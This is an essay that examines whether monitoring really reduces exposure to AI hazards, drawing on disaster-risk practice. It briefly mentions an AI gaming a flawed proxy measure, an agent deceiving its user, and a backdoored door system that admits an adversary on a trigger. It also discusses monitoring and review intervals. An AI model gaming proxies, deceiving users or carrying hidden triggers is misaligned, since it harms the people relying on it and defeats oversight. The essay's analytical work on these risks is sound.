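# Monitoring and deployment limits as ways to reduce exposure to AI hazards

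## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in machine learning safety

Risk analysts commonly divide a risk into three parts. The hazard is whatever can do the harm, such as a flood or a toxic chemical. Exposure is who and what the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how badly it would harm them. The division is useful because each part has its own remedy. One can weaken the hazard, keep people away from it, or protect the people who stay. Since 2021, some researchers in machine learning (ML) safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, have used the same division to explain the purpose of their work.

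Disaster planners reduce exposure largely through location, using land-use planning and evacuation. ML safety researchers borrowed the term but paired it with monitoring, which means identifying hazards in or from an AI system, either by inspecting it before release or by watching it in use. This pairing is odd because monitoring does not itself move anyone out of a hazard's way, just as a flood gauge measures the water but leaves the houses where they are. Judging whether it makes sense requires the definitions and some history.

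### The definitions and the equation

The fullest account of hazard, exposure and vulnerability is in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing existential risks from AI, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. It defines a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm". For AI, this is usually a system's harmful behaviour or somebody's misuse of the system. Exposure is the extent to which "elements", such as people, property and systems, come up against hazards. Vulnerability is susceptibility to the damage that hazards do, or any factor that increases this susceptibility.

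Hendrycks and Mazeika's notion of exposure is broader than the one used in disaster work. *Exposure* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), applies the word to people and tangible assets located in hazard-prone areas. Hendrycks and Mazeika's version doesn't refer to location, which is sensible for software, but it also leaves open what counts as being within reach of an AI system.

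They combine the three parts in an equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hendrycks and Mazeika call this equation "notional". "Hazard" here covers both a hazard's severity and its prevalence, and the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". The equation is not meant for calculating a numerical risk, but it does show that lowering any one factor lowers the risk, even when the other two stay the same. For example, a shark is a hazard, but it poses no risk if nobody goes into the water.

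They also mention an extended form that divides the product by the ability to cope, meaning the ability to recover afterwards. They write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, this ability might be zero, which would make the risk infinite.

Hendrycks later wrote a textbook in which he unpacks the hazard term into probability and severity and adds up the results over all hazardous events *h*:

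Risk = Σ P(*h*) × severity(*h*) × exposure(*h*) × vulnerability(*h*)

The textbook illustrates exposure, probability, severity and vulnerability with a slippery floor. Exposure rises when more people walk across the floor or when it stays slippery for longer. Probability is the chance that someone who walks across it will slip. Severity depends on how hard the floor is, and vulnerability depends on the age and bone strength of the person who falls. On this account, exposure and probability matter before the accident, while severity and vulnerability matter during it. Exposure in this example does not depend on whether anyone has noticed that the floor is wet.

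### Four research areas, and what counts as monitoring

The research areas came from a roadmap for the field. Hendrycks (2021), in *Unsolved ML safety problems*, a summary first published on the blog of Berkeley's AI research lab, announced a paper on "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" that he was releasing with researchers from Google Brain and OpenAI. The roadmap has four parts:

- Robustness research builds systems that withstand hazards, such as rare events and deliberate attacks.
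- Monitoring research builds tools that help human operators identify hazards and inspect ML systems.
- Alignment research makes models less hazardous in themselves, by creating safe objectives and having systems pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety research addresses the setting in which a model operates, for instance the insecure software around it or the poor decisions of the institutions that direct it.

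The roadmap lists five problems under monitoring. One is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs or behaviour unlike what a system has met before. Hendrycks shows an image classifier that confidently labels a picture belonging to none of its categories; a working detector would have passed the picture to a person. Another is calibration, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. A third is honest outputs, which are statements that match what the model holds to be true. Honesty in this sense is weaker than truthfulness because a model can be honest and still mistaken, as Hendrycks explained in a later workshop talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*.

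Backdoors are hidden behaviours that an adversary plants in a model, often by slipping poisoned examples into its training data. The model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. The 2021 summary gives the example of a facial recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets the adversary in when he wears a particular pair of glasses. Emergent capabilities are unplanned abilities that a model acquires as it grows. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned arithmetic without explicit training in it. Users sometimes discover such abilities only after release.

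All five either provide information about a system or make the model's own reports more useful to the people reading them. None of them changes who uses a system, what it connects to or how freely it acts. An operator who learns of a backdoor may well change one of these things next, but that is a separate step. The roadmap's vocabulary makes this step easy to overlook, because it describes its areas as withstanding, identifying or reducing hazards, and none is devoted to limiting exposure to them.

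### How monitoring came to stand for exposure

The link between monitoring and reduced exposure first appears in the 2021 summary, where Hendrycks wrote that anomaly detectors can warn operators of potential hazards and that "this can help them reduce their exposure to hazards". The detector issues a warning, and the operators then act to lower their exposure. He hedged both steps with "can" and added that anomaly detectors based on deep learning are not highly reliable.

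A footnote in the roadmap's appendix illustrates the idea with another wet floor. A fan that dries the floor reduces the hazard, and young adults run less risk than the elderly because they are less vulnerable. People who heed the wet-floor signs reduce their exposure, and this part of the example represents monitoring. It is the best example in this literature for treating monitoring as a way to reduce exposure, but the sign works only if walkers read it, have another way round, and take it. When the footnote restates the point in general terms a few lines later, it omits this condition and states only that monitoring reduces exposure to hazards. The appendix still calls systemic safety "external safety", which suggests that the footnote dates from an early draft.

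The same appendix includes a table of the kinds of hazard for which each research problem is said to "directly" reduce vulnerability or exposure. Anomaly detection is ticked for all five kinds, from long-tailed events to deception. The word "directly" is hard to reconcile with the wet-floor sign. The table also doesn't separate vulnerability from exposure, so a reader cannot tell which one a tick refers to.

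In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that areas of safety research can be viewed as addressing different components of the risk equation for a given hazard. In their scheme, robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the prevalence and severity of hazards inherent in a model. Systemic safety addresses all three factors. They give no argument for the claim about monitoring, though they say earlier in the paper that anomaly detection reduces exposure. The scheme leaves out two steps from the 2021 summary, in which the detector gives a warning and a human responds before exposure falls.

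In the later talk, Hendrycks said that monitoring tries to "identify hazards in models, or reduce our exposure to them". This merges identifying hazards with reducing exposure, which the 2021 summary had kept separate, though it would be unfair to read much into one "or" in a transcript. The talk also describes what might follow a detection. A detector could flag odd behaviour for human review, or it could force the model onto a fallback policy, a cautious default way of acting. In the second case the system's behaviour changes automatically, but the change comes from the fallback policy, which the detector only triggers.

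The textbook repeats the scheme with one small improvement. In it, Hendrycks says researchers reduce exposure to hazards "by monitoring and avoiding them", and avoiding a hazard does reduce exposure to it. But the research he lists under this heading is transparency, trojan (backdoor) detection and anomaly detection, which are ways of monitoring hazards, not avoiding them.

### The everyday examples against the mapping

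The problem with the 2022 mapping is easiest to see by comparing it with the paper's own examples of the equation. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss three familiar risks before AI, and for each they name a way to lower every factor. The last row of the table shows their assignment for AI.

| Risk | Lower the hazard | Lower the exposure | Lower the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak from a plant | Less dangerous chemicals | Build the plant far from populated areas | Protective clothing for workers |
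| Car crash | Drive slower | Use less dangerous roads | Wear a seatbelt |
| Data leak through outside vendors | More trusted vendors | Less vendor access to rooms with sensitive data | Encrypt the data |
| Harm from an AI system | Alignment | Monitoring | Robustness |

In the first three rows, the exposure column lists measures based on distance, routes and access. These measures work before anything goes wrong, whether or not anybody detects a leak, a skidding car or a dishonest vendor. The column doesn't list a gas sensor inside the plant, though one would be useful. For AI, however, it lists monitoring, which is the equivalent of that sensor.

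The vendor example makes this especially puzzling, because it applies almost unchanged to AI. With an AI agent in place of the vendor and a database in place of the room, lowering exposure means giving the agent access to less data. The same section of the paper lists least privilege among its safe design principles, meaning that agents should have only the permissions and power their tasks require, but the paper never connects this principle to the exposure term. Systemic safety, which can also lower exposure in the paper's scheme, might have included such limits, but the examples given for it are malicious applications of AI and poor epistemics (roughly, bad collective reasoning).

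The sources differ on whose exposure is reduced. When Hendrycks and Mazeika apply their concepts to anomaly detection, they write that it helps reduce "an operator's exposure to hazards". The 2021 summary also describes operators reducing their own exposure. The talk refers to "our" exposure without specifying who "we" are. The claim that anomaly detection reduces exposure is most plausible for operators, because someone who relies on a model's output can temporarily stop relying on it when they learn that the model is handling unfamiliar inputs.

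The claim that monitoring reduces exposure is weaker for people other than the operator. Suppose an inspection reveals the backdoor in the building's door system. If the manager disconnects the system, the people inside are no longer exposed to the backdoor, but if he leaves it running while the supplier works on a repair, they are as exposed as before, and probably nobody has told them. The definition of exposure covers people, property and systems in general, so a measure that reaches only the operator addresses a small part of it.

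A further difficulty is that the hazard, and what is exposed or vulnerable to it, change from one part of the ML mapping to the next. In the chemical plant example, the hazard is always the leak, and the people near it are exposed and vulnerable. In the ML mapping, robustness protects the model from adversaries and strange inputs, so the model is the vulnerable thing; in the talk, Hendrycks speaks of reducing vulnerabilities "inside of models". Under alignment, the model is the hazard, and under monitoring, an operator is exposed to it. All three are reasonable research programmes, but they do not lower three factors of one risk "for a given hazard", as the 2022 paper puts it. The people whom an AI system might harm hardly appear in any of the three.

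Monitoring contributes to lower exposure, at least indirectly, but it also contributes to the other factors in the risk equation, so an indirect contribution is no reason to classify it under exposure in particular. Reading the equation loosely has some merit, because it is only notional. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that safety emerges from many interacting factors, and they warn against demanding a direct link between a piece of research and a particular failure. But they note that anomaly detection can catch unusual behaviour before a system drifts into a more hazardous state, which means that monitoring can reduce hazard as well as exposure.

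Hendrycks's textbook uses the example of proxy gaming, in which an AI system exploits flaws in the measure that stands in for its real goal. To reduce exposure, he recommends better monitoring for anomalous behaviour, so that people notice the gaming early. His recommendations for reducing the hazard include controlling how much power the AI has, and those for reducing vulnerability include depending less on AIs. These last two measures restrict what a system may do and how much people hand over to it. Although Hendrycks classifies them under hazard and vulnerability, they resemble more literal ways of reducing exposure, such as putting a plant far away or locking a room.

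A few pages later, however, he uses "exposure" in its ordinary sense. He writes that more exposure to a hazard means more risk, so an autonomous vehicle is much more likely to make a mistake on a journey of 1,000 decisions than on one of 10. If the vehicle gets each decision right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 1% over the short journey and about 63% over the long one. The risk is lower on the short journey because the vehicle makes fewer decisions, even though it is no more reliable or closely monitored.

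## How disaster-risk practice lowers exposure

UNDRR defines exposure by location and measures it by the number of people or the types of assets in a hazard-prone area. To estimate the risk from a particular hazard, disaster analysts combine this measure with how vulnerable those people and assets are to the hazard and how well they can cope with it.

Suppose that 150 of a town's 1,000 houses stand on land that the river can flood. The town's exposure is those 150 houses and the people in them. If the owners raise half of those houses on stilts, the town becomes less vulnerable, but its exposure stays the same. Installing a river gauge doesn't change the exposure either. Exposure falls only if some of the houses or people are elsewhere when the river floods.

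Exposure is hard to count accurately. Household surveys, aerial photographs and architectural drawings give good local detail, but only for particular projects. According to UNDRR, most developing countries have no complete public inventory even of their public infrastructure. Global data sets use censuses and remote sensing, and can be too coarse to show conditions in a single district. The numbers also go out of date as people move and cities spread.

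UNDRR illustrates the importance of exposure with two Category 5 typhoons that hit the north-west Pacific within weeks of each other in 2013. Lekima's winds peaked at around 240 km/h, and it had no impact on people or assets. Haiyan, whose winds peaked at 315 km/h, affected 11 million people, caused more than 6,000 casualties and cost more than $1.5 billion. UNDRR attributes the difference to what lay in each storm's path.

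That can't be the whole explanation, because Haiyan was also the stronger storm. Its winds were about 30% faster, and since wind pressure rises with the square of speed, they would push on a building about 70% harder. Lekima is the limiting case, a Category 5 typhoon that did no harm because nobody was in its way. We can't tell from this comparison how many of Haiyan's victims would have survived a storm of Lekima's strength.

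### Before an event: planning, bans, distances and buyouts

Planners can lower exposure both before a harmful event and during it. Exposure before an event is what lies within a hazard's reach, such as the houses on a flood plain on a dry day. Exposure during an event is what is still within reach once the event has begun. For example, all 10,000 residents of a seaside town are exposed to tsunamis on an ordinary morning. If an earthquake sends a tsunami towards the town and 9,000 residents reach high ground in time, only 1,000 people are still exposed when it arrives, along with every house.

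Before a disaster happens, a land-use planning authority can work out where floods, landslides or storm surges can reach and steer homes, hospitals and factories elsewhere. The strictest version is a building ban. *International Guidelines on Natural and Nature-Based Features for Flood Risk Management* explains that, with some exceptions, the Netherlands doesn't allow new houses in its flood plains. People who live there would be in immediate danger whenever the river ran high. The ban reduces the hazard as well as the exposure, because building on a flood plain seals the soil and sends more rain into the river.

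Safety distances around chemical plants are based on the same reasoning, with a leak or an explosion in place of the flood. The authority keeps homes and schools out of a zone whose size depends on how far the gas or the blast could travel. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested a measure of this kind, building a plant far from populated areas. The rule has to apply to neighbouring land as well as the plant, because a town could otherwise grow up to the plant's fence.

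Building bans and minimum distances do little for houses already in hazardous areas. For these, a government can offer a buyout, in which it purchases a flood-prone home, demolishes it and keeps the land permanently empty. However, a family that then buys another house beside the same river is as exposed as it was before. A programme that reports only the number of homes demolished may therefore overstate how many people it has moved out of danger.

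Moving people away is difficult even after a catastrophe. *Five years after Typhoon Haiyan, scores still in harm's way* (Macaraig, 2018) describes a man who fled Haiyan and was living in the same coastal area five years later. The article presents his return as typical of the struggle in developing countries to move people out of the most dangerous zones. People stay partly because coasts, volcanic slopes and flood plains offer economic benefits, and some of these places have cultural or religious significance for them, as UNDRR acknowledges. People who move away lose these benefits whether or not a disaster comes.

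These measures depend on knowing beforehand where the water can go, but not on detecting a flood on the day. *Heeding the Lessons of Super Typhoon Haiyan*, in The ASEAN Magazine, reports that in 2014, a year after the typhoon, a Philippine government project produced flood, landslide and storm-surge maps for 171 cities and municipalities that Haiyan had affected. Planners can use such maps years ahead, without a deadline. Observation therefore contributes to avoidance too, though again someone has to act on it, for example by refusing a permit or moving a school.

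### During an event: warning and evacuation

When people already live within reach of a hazard, they can still get away from it in time. UNDRR's example is the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004. Everyone in the wave's reach was at risk, whatever their income, ethnicity or social class, so being less vulnerable in the usual ways was no help. UNDRR concludes that nothing except getting people away in time could have saved lives, and that this depends on reliable warning and good preparation. (Specialists disagree over whether evacuation plans lower exposure or vulnerability.)

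Early warning is a case where monitoring helps lower exposure, and it is the best precedent for ML safety's pairing of the two. But monitoring only lowers exposure if someone detects the hazard, forecasts where it will go, warns the people in its path, and decides that they should leave, and if those people then move.

An incident in Barbados shows all five steps. On 4 August 2024, the island's meteorological service was monitoring a tropical wave, a weather disturbance that can bring storms, as a large outdoor concert was about to start. It forecast thunderstorms and issued a watch, which it later upgraded to a warning in coordination with the emergency department and a government minister. The authorities postponed the concert and evacuated the venue. UNDRR's *Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems 2025* (2025) reports that lightning then struck several times within five kilometres,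 and that a slight westward shift could have brought the storm over the site, with its metal stage and thousands of visitors. Because the storm missed, nobody can say how many lives the evacuation saved, but it was a sensible decision given what officials knew.

The same sequence can work across an ocean. In July 2025, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center sent its first threat messages within 10 minutes of a magnitude 8.8 earthquake near Kamchatka, in Russia's far east. Japan evacuated about 1.9 million people. In the Galápagos, more than 2,300 people left high-risk areas hours before waves of about 1.3 metres came ashore, according to allAfrica's *From Japan to Rwanda, Early Warnings Are Saving Lives* (2026).

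If any step fails, people remain exposed. When glacial floods struck Nepal in August 2026, communities downstream received little or no warning and had almost no time to evacuate, as ABC Color's *La mortalidad en los países con sistemas de alerta temprana por desastres* (2026) reports. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, later put the death toll at more than 1,300, according to Qazinform's *2026 set to rank among 4 warmest years on record, WMO says* (2026).

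People who follow a warning and evacuate may still be in danger if their shelter is also exposed to the hazard. The ASEAN Magazine reports that a storm-surge map, which closely matched the actual flooding from Typhoon Haiyan, showed almost all the evacuation centres in areas exposed to the surge.

More often, people receive a warning but cannot act on it. For the World Risk Poll 2026, Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories and asked adults about disasters in the previous five years. Down To Earth's *One in three people unable to act on disaster warnings* (2026) reports that four in five of those affected had received at least one warning, but 36% of those warned were unable to take any protective action. These shares imply that only about half of the affected adults were both warned and able to act. In low-income countries, 64% received a warning and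 48% of those acted on it, so about 31% of affected adults did both.

These numbers probably overstate how well the warnings work, because surveys can include only survivors. They also count any protective action, not just leaving. In Rwanda, a tea farmer who heard that heavy rain was coming within 48 hours reinforced her terraces, cleared her water channels and stored her dried leaves. Storing the leaves reduced their exposure by keeping them out of the rain. The terraces were still exposed, but reinforcing them made them less vulnerable.

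The poll suggests that repeating warnings makes them work better. In it, 37% of people who received one warning took protective action, compared with 64% of those who received three. But people who get three warnings may also live in places with better roads and shelters, so repetition may not explain the whole difference.

### How much warning systems save

The figure UN agencies quote most often compares disaster deaths in countries with stronger and weaker early warning systems. According to allAfrica, the 2026 edition of UNDRR and WMO's joint report on early warning found that countries with substantial to comprehensive systems had disaster mortality 6.1 times lower, and 3.2 times fewer people affected, than countries with limited to moderate ones. An earlier edition, UNDRR's *2024 Report on the Global Status of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Systems* (2024), gives the rates behind a similar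 mortality ratio. From 2005 to 2023, countries with weaker systems had 3.79 disaster deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.63 in countries with stronger systems.

The sixfold difference in deaths does not establish that warning systems cut deaths by that much. The 2026 report itself calls the relationship a "strong correlation", according to Europa Press' *El 70% de los países tiene sistemas de alerta temprana*. Countries that can afford good warning systems can generally also afford solid houses, hospitals and rescue services. PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* notes that mortality risk is closely related to income and the quality of risk governance, and a simple comparison of two groups of countries doesn't control for either.

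Another problem is that the rates divide deaths by a country's whole population, not by the number of people in hazard-prone areas. A country where few people live near a dangerous river or coast will have a low rate even if its warnings are poor. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of warnings from the effect of exposure before the event.

The score relies on countries' reports of their own capabilities, and UNDRR says that some may have systems they haven't reported. It combines four pillars: knowledge of disaster risk; detection, monitoring and forecasting; communication of warnings; and preparedness to respond. Only the second is monitoring in the ordinary sense. A country with excellent satellites but no evacuation plans would not get a top score, so even if all of the sixfold difference were causal, it would be the effect of all four pillars together. In the 2024 report,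 only a third of countries had plans for early action.

Warning is also limited because people who evacuate must leave their houses behind, however much the warning chain improves. This may help explain a pattern in UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics* (2026), which compiles countries' reports on their disaster losses. Between 2005–2014 and 2016–2025, average mortality fell by 65%, from 2.12 to 0.75 per 100,000 people, while the number of people affected by disasters doubled, from 1,227 to 2,449 per 100,000. We would expect something like this if more people were surviving and returning to ruined houses. Fuller reporting could also account for part of the rise, and a ten-year average depends heavily on which catastrophes fall within it.

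### The levee effect

A levee is an embankment that lowers the hazard on land beside a river by keeping out ordinary floods. It can also raise exposure, because people build on the land once it stays dry. Researchers call this the levee effect.

Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain that floods once every ten years, so that an average of 10 houses flood per year. The town then builds a levee that stops all but the once-a-century flood, and the average drops to one house per year. If the protected land attracts another 900 houses, the average returns to 10, as high as it was before the levee. The damage now comes in one flood a century that hits all 1,000 houses, whose owners may never have experienced a flood.

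The best evidence on how far this happens comes from *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management*, in which Ding, Lin and colleagues studied the contiguous United States. They combined a national levee database with decades of annual land-cover maps. They aligned the sites by the year each levee was built, added up their urban area, and compared how fast it grew before and after construction. They then did the same for the surrounding counties, because American towns were expanding anyway. Urban growth accelerated by 62% on the flood plains behind the levees and by 29% in the counties. Nearly half of the acceleration behind the levees therefore matched the acceleration in the surrounding counties.

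Ding and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as a clear change in how people perceived the risk, which goes somewhat beyond the data. Maps of buildings don't record beliefs, and a town may build a levee because it already plans to expand onto the flood plain. The pattern also varied from place to place. *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* shows several counties where urban growth slowed after the levee went up. The team also notes that it measured urban expansion, not the resulting flood risk.

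Figures on flood losses are consistent with the levee effect but don't prove it. Knox et al. (2022) note that economic losses from US floods were 2.5 times higher in the second half of the twentieth century, at $3 billion a year, after the country had spent billions on flood protection. The country also became much richer and more populous over those decades, so there was more to lose on flood plains, with or without levees.

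A levee can be well worth its cost overall and still leave some households worse off than they would have been without it. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* summarises a study of the Mississippi River system in which levees raised the risk of flood damage for a third of the homes behind them. The same levees prevented $51 million of damage a year in the district the researchers examined.

The later American data are more encouraging. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s onwards, and they credit laws that restricted building on flood plains. If they are right, both measures were needed, because the levees lowered the hazard and the building rules stopped exposure from growing in response.

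### Avoidance first, warning for the rest

UNDRR's guidance first recommends avoiding exposure where possible, through land-use planning and decisions about location that keep people and assets out of harm's way "in the first place". Where planners can't avoid exposure, it recommends protective structures and other ways of preventing or mitigating the risk. In its tsunami example, these are warning and evacuation, followed by insurance or other finance to compensate for losses.

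Avoidance comes first for several reasons. People who build away from a flood plain don't need a working sensor, a phone signal or a passable road to stay safe on the night of a flood. Avoidance also protects property as well as lives, and it helps with hazards that are still hard to predict, which include earthquakes and landslides according to UNDRR's 2024 report.

But avoidance is often impossible or too expensive, so planners use other measures. India's programme against glacial floods in the Himalayas began with an inventory of 195 high-risk lakes. According to UNDRR's 2025 report, its measures include drawing down lakes so that less water can burst out, installing automatic weather stations above 5,000 metres, and planning with the communities below. Japan can't move its coastal cities inland. In July 2025 a tsunami warning got 1.9 million people away from the shore, but a high enough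 wave would still have destroyed their homes.

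## What it means to be exposed to an AI system

Location doesn't determine who is exposed to an AI system, whereas a planner can find out who is exposed to a river by mapping the land it can flood. People living next to the data centre that runs the system are in no more danger from its mistakes than people on another continent, and two colleagues at adjacent desks may differ completely in how much the same system can harm them.

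Exposure to an AI system depends on people's connections to it rather than their location. A system can harm someone only through a channel that carries its output to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI failures could become catastrophes, lists four channels: a software tool, a communication interface, an organisation's workflow, and a person who acts on what the system produces. Identical models can therefore carry different risks. A copy in an isolated test environment may make the same mistakes as a copy that talks to the public and runs software, but its mistakes reach hardly anyone.

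*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for AI agents, makes a similar distinction. An agent's underlying model determines how prone it is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether the misbehaviour becomes a harmful action. An agent that only has tools for reasoning can deceive its user, but it can't itself send an email or alter a database. In the risk equation, the tendency to misbehave is part of the hazard, and the tools help determine the exposure.

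### Four measures of reach

Exposure to an AI system depends mostly on four things: how many people the system can affect, which other systems and data it can reach, which decisions depend on it, and how long it acts unsupervised. Each can change while the other three stay the same.

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run the pumps at a station that supplies 1,000 homes. The agent can control the pumps and read the pressure sensors. The company relies on the agent's demand forecasts to decide when to refill a reservoir. Every hour, an engineer who can override the agent reviews what it has done. Each row below the starting point makes one change to this arrangement.

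| Change | Homes supplied | Systems and data in reach | Decisions that depend on it | Time between reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | Pumps, sensors | Refilling the reservoir | 1 hour |
| A new estate joins the network | 3,000 | Pumps, sensors | Refilling the reservoir | 1 hour |
| The agent gets access to billing records | 1,000 | Pumps, sensors, billing records | Refilling the reservoir | 1 hour |
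| Repair crews start using the forecasts | 1,000 | Pumps, sensors | Refilling the reservoir, closing pipes for repair | 1 hour |
| The engineer cuts back the reviews | 1,000 | Pumps, sensors | Refilling the reservoir | 24 hours |

The agent is equally prone to error in every row, but all four changes increase exposure. When the new estate joins the network, exposure rises even though no one has changed the agent, much as exposure to flooding rises when people build houses behind a levee.

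The number of people affected can also grow quickly. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024), a philosophical paper that applies disaster-risk concepts to AI, points out that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it was an existing model adapted for conversation, not a dramatic technical advance. But it was free and easy to use, and it had a million users within five days.

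Access counts towards exposure even if the agent never uses it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars that an agent's action can reach. This number includes dormant permissions, because an attacker could activate them. The paper compares this to how bank regulators treat credit that a bank has promised but customers haven't yet drawn. On this view, the billing records are exposed from the day the water company gives the agent access to them.

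Dependence is easier to miss because it can grow without any change to the system or its permissions. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for evaluating how AI agents handle risky actions, scores how many people, files or services an action affects directly and, separately, how much else relies on them. An agent that alters a single component may disrupt hundreds of services that run through it. The framework also distinguishes dependence from susceptibility to damage. It gives the example of a load balancer, which shares incoming traffic among servers. Much depends on the load balancer, but a brief restart does it little harm.

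*Recursive Governance* (2026) offers a five-step scale of autonomy for describing unsupervised time. At the first step, a person approves every action. At the second, actions go ahead after a delay unless somebody intervenes. At the third, a person reviews the logs once a day, and at the fourth, a person sees only exceptions. At the fifth, nobody reviews individual actions. The scheme separately scores impact, which is the most harm a wrong output could do. However, its example of the highest impact score is an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation, so combining the two scores counts some of the missing supervision twice.

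Errors add up over an agent's steps as they do over the journey of Hendrycks's autonomous vehicle, and the paper on financial stability gives the general formula. If each step has a chance *h* of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in *T* steps is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

Suppose the water agent acts once a minute and one action in 1,000 is harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful action between two reviews is about 6% when the engineer looks every hour and about 76% when she looks once a day. The agent takes 1,440 actions a day and errs equally often in both cases, but with daily reviews its errors can do damage for longer before anyone can step in.

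The four measures are distinct, but they can be high together. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026), a proposal for listing the security-relevant features of AI agents, plotted 13 agents by their autonomy and by the riskiness of their tools. Seven were high on both. A sample of 13 is too small to show how common this is, but an agent with powerful tools deserves more attention if it also has little supervision.

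### Who or what is exposed

Published definitions of exposure to AI differ on what is exposed. Zanotti and colleagues stay closest to disaster practice, defining exposure as "what could be harmed", which includes people and material assets such as buildings. This definition rightly emphasizes potential victims, but it gives no way to find them without a map.

*Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 risk assessment frameworks from governments, companies and other organisations. It defines exposure as people, property and systems "located within zones affected by AI-related hazards", a definition adapted from a traditional risk management framework, but doesn't explain what a zone would be for software. It also defines vulnerability as an internal weakness of the AI system, not of the people exposed to it. Under these definitions,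 teaching pensioners to recognise AI-generated scams would not count as reducing vulnerability.

Xia and colleagues report that 15 of the 16 frameworks consider exposure. None of the frameworks specifies which risk factors it covers, so the reviewers inferred this from each one's questions and recommendations. The result suggests that most frameworks address in some way who or what might be harmed, but it doesn't show that they share a concept of exposure.

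*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) describes exposure in three different ways in a single section. It first adapts a definition from climate science, in which exposure is "what might be affected by the hazard source". It then considers an AI system that assesses how likely offenders are to reoffend, and lists adverse effects on legal principles, such as equality and the right to a defence, under exposure. When it explains how to work out the severity of a risk, it identifies the exposed asset as "the AI system and its applications". The defendant, who could stay in prison because of a wrong assessment, appears only under vulnerability, through attributes such as ethnicity and education.

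This is probably loose wording, since the whole chapter is about protecting people's rights. But the three answers have different practical consequences. If the AI system is the exposed asset, then protecting the system from harm would count as reducing exposure. If legal principles are exposed, a court that uses the tool on 10,000 defendants has the same exposure as a court that uses it on ten, because the principles are the same.

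In computer security, it is more natural to treat exposure as a property of the system, and people ask how exposed a weakness is. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risks of AI systems in operation, uses "technical exposure" in this way. It scores a flaw that combines bias, declining performance and a security failure at 0.80, and a narrow flaw at 0.50. Someone using this meaning will look for defects in the model, whereas a disaster planner would look for people the model could harm.

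*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets "interact with or are dependent on AI systems". This is the only one of the four definitions that explicitly mentions dependence, which is an advantage. The paper reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. The 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 industry sectors were to 24 AI risks.

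Saeri and colleagues treated exposure as part of vulnerability, along with sensitivity, which is how much the actor would suffer if the hazard materialised. The experts gave one score for both. The scores for infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power and data for AI, show why this is a problem. The median expert rated them 2 out of 5 on most risks, although their operations involve AI constantly and much of their business may depend on it. The experts may have thought these companies were highly exposed but hard to hurt, or they may have had a different idea of exposure in mind, and a combined score can't distinguish the two.

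The same ambiguity affects work that reuses the scores. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a companion study of the world's largest companies, found that companies in more vulnerable sectors were more likely to acknowledge AI risks. They may have been responding to how much they use AI, how badly it could hurt them, or both.

### Why the classification is unstable

These disagreements extend to the measures themselves. Each of the four appears under exposure in one source and under something else in another.

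| Measure | Under exposure | Under another heading |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Zanotti and colleagues | Size of the harm (*CENTRY*) |
| Systems and data in reach | The paper on financial stability, as blast radius | Hazard (Hendrycks, as the AI's power) |
| Dependent decisions | Saeri and colleagues | Vulnerability (Hendrycks, as dependence on AIs) |
| Unsupervised time | Hendrycks, as how long the floor stays slippery | Probability of harm (the paper on financial stability) |

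*CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for estimating AI risk over time, has no separate term for exposure. It defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, and treats the number of people and systems affected, and how fast effects spread, as features of each harmful outcome. This works well for calculating total risk but is less useful for choosing a remedy, because it doesn't distinguish making a system safer from reducing people's exposure to it.

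The classification can also shift within one paper. Zanotti and colleagues put evacuation plans under vulnerability, together with shelters and emergency supplies. That is reasonable because a plan alone doesn't move anyone out of danger, but carrying out the evacuation reduces exposure.

They classify closing an unsafe bridge as reducing exposure, but banning asbestos as reducing the hazard. In both cases an authority stops people from using something that remains as dangerous as it was. Their treatment of large language models has the same problem. They suggest limiting the use of these models for medical diagnosis, because the models sometimes invent facts and a misdiagnosis can be fatal, and they call this mitigating the hazard. But they call releasing a model to a limited number of users at first "intervening on exposure".

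A ban on medical use of a language model can count as reducing either the hazard or exposure to it, depending on how the hazard is described. If the hazard is a wrong diagnosis by the model, the ban makes it rarer. If the hazard is the model's tendency to invent facts, the ban doesn't change that tendency but keeps patients from being exposed to it. Both descriptions are legitimate, but an analyst who switches between them can classify almost any restriction either way.

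We can classify restrictions consistently by treating the system's own behaviour as the hazard and asking whether a restriction changes it. Zanotti and colleagues mention two ways to limit medical use. Constraining the answers that a tool can give changes its behaviour and so reduces the hazard. Regulating where people may use the tool reduces exposure instead. A hospital that follows such a rule still has the same model with the same flaws, but its patients are no longer exposed to them.

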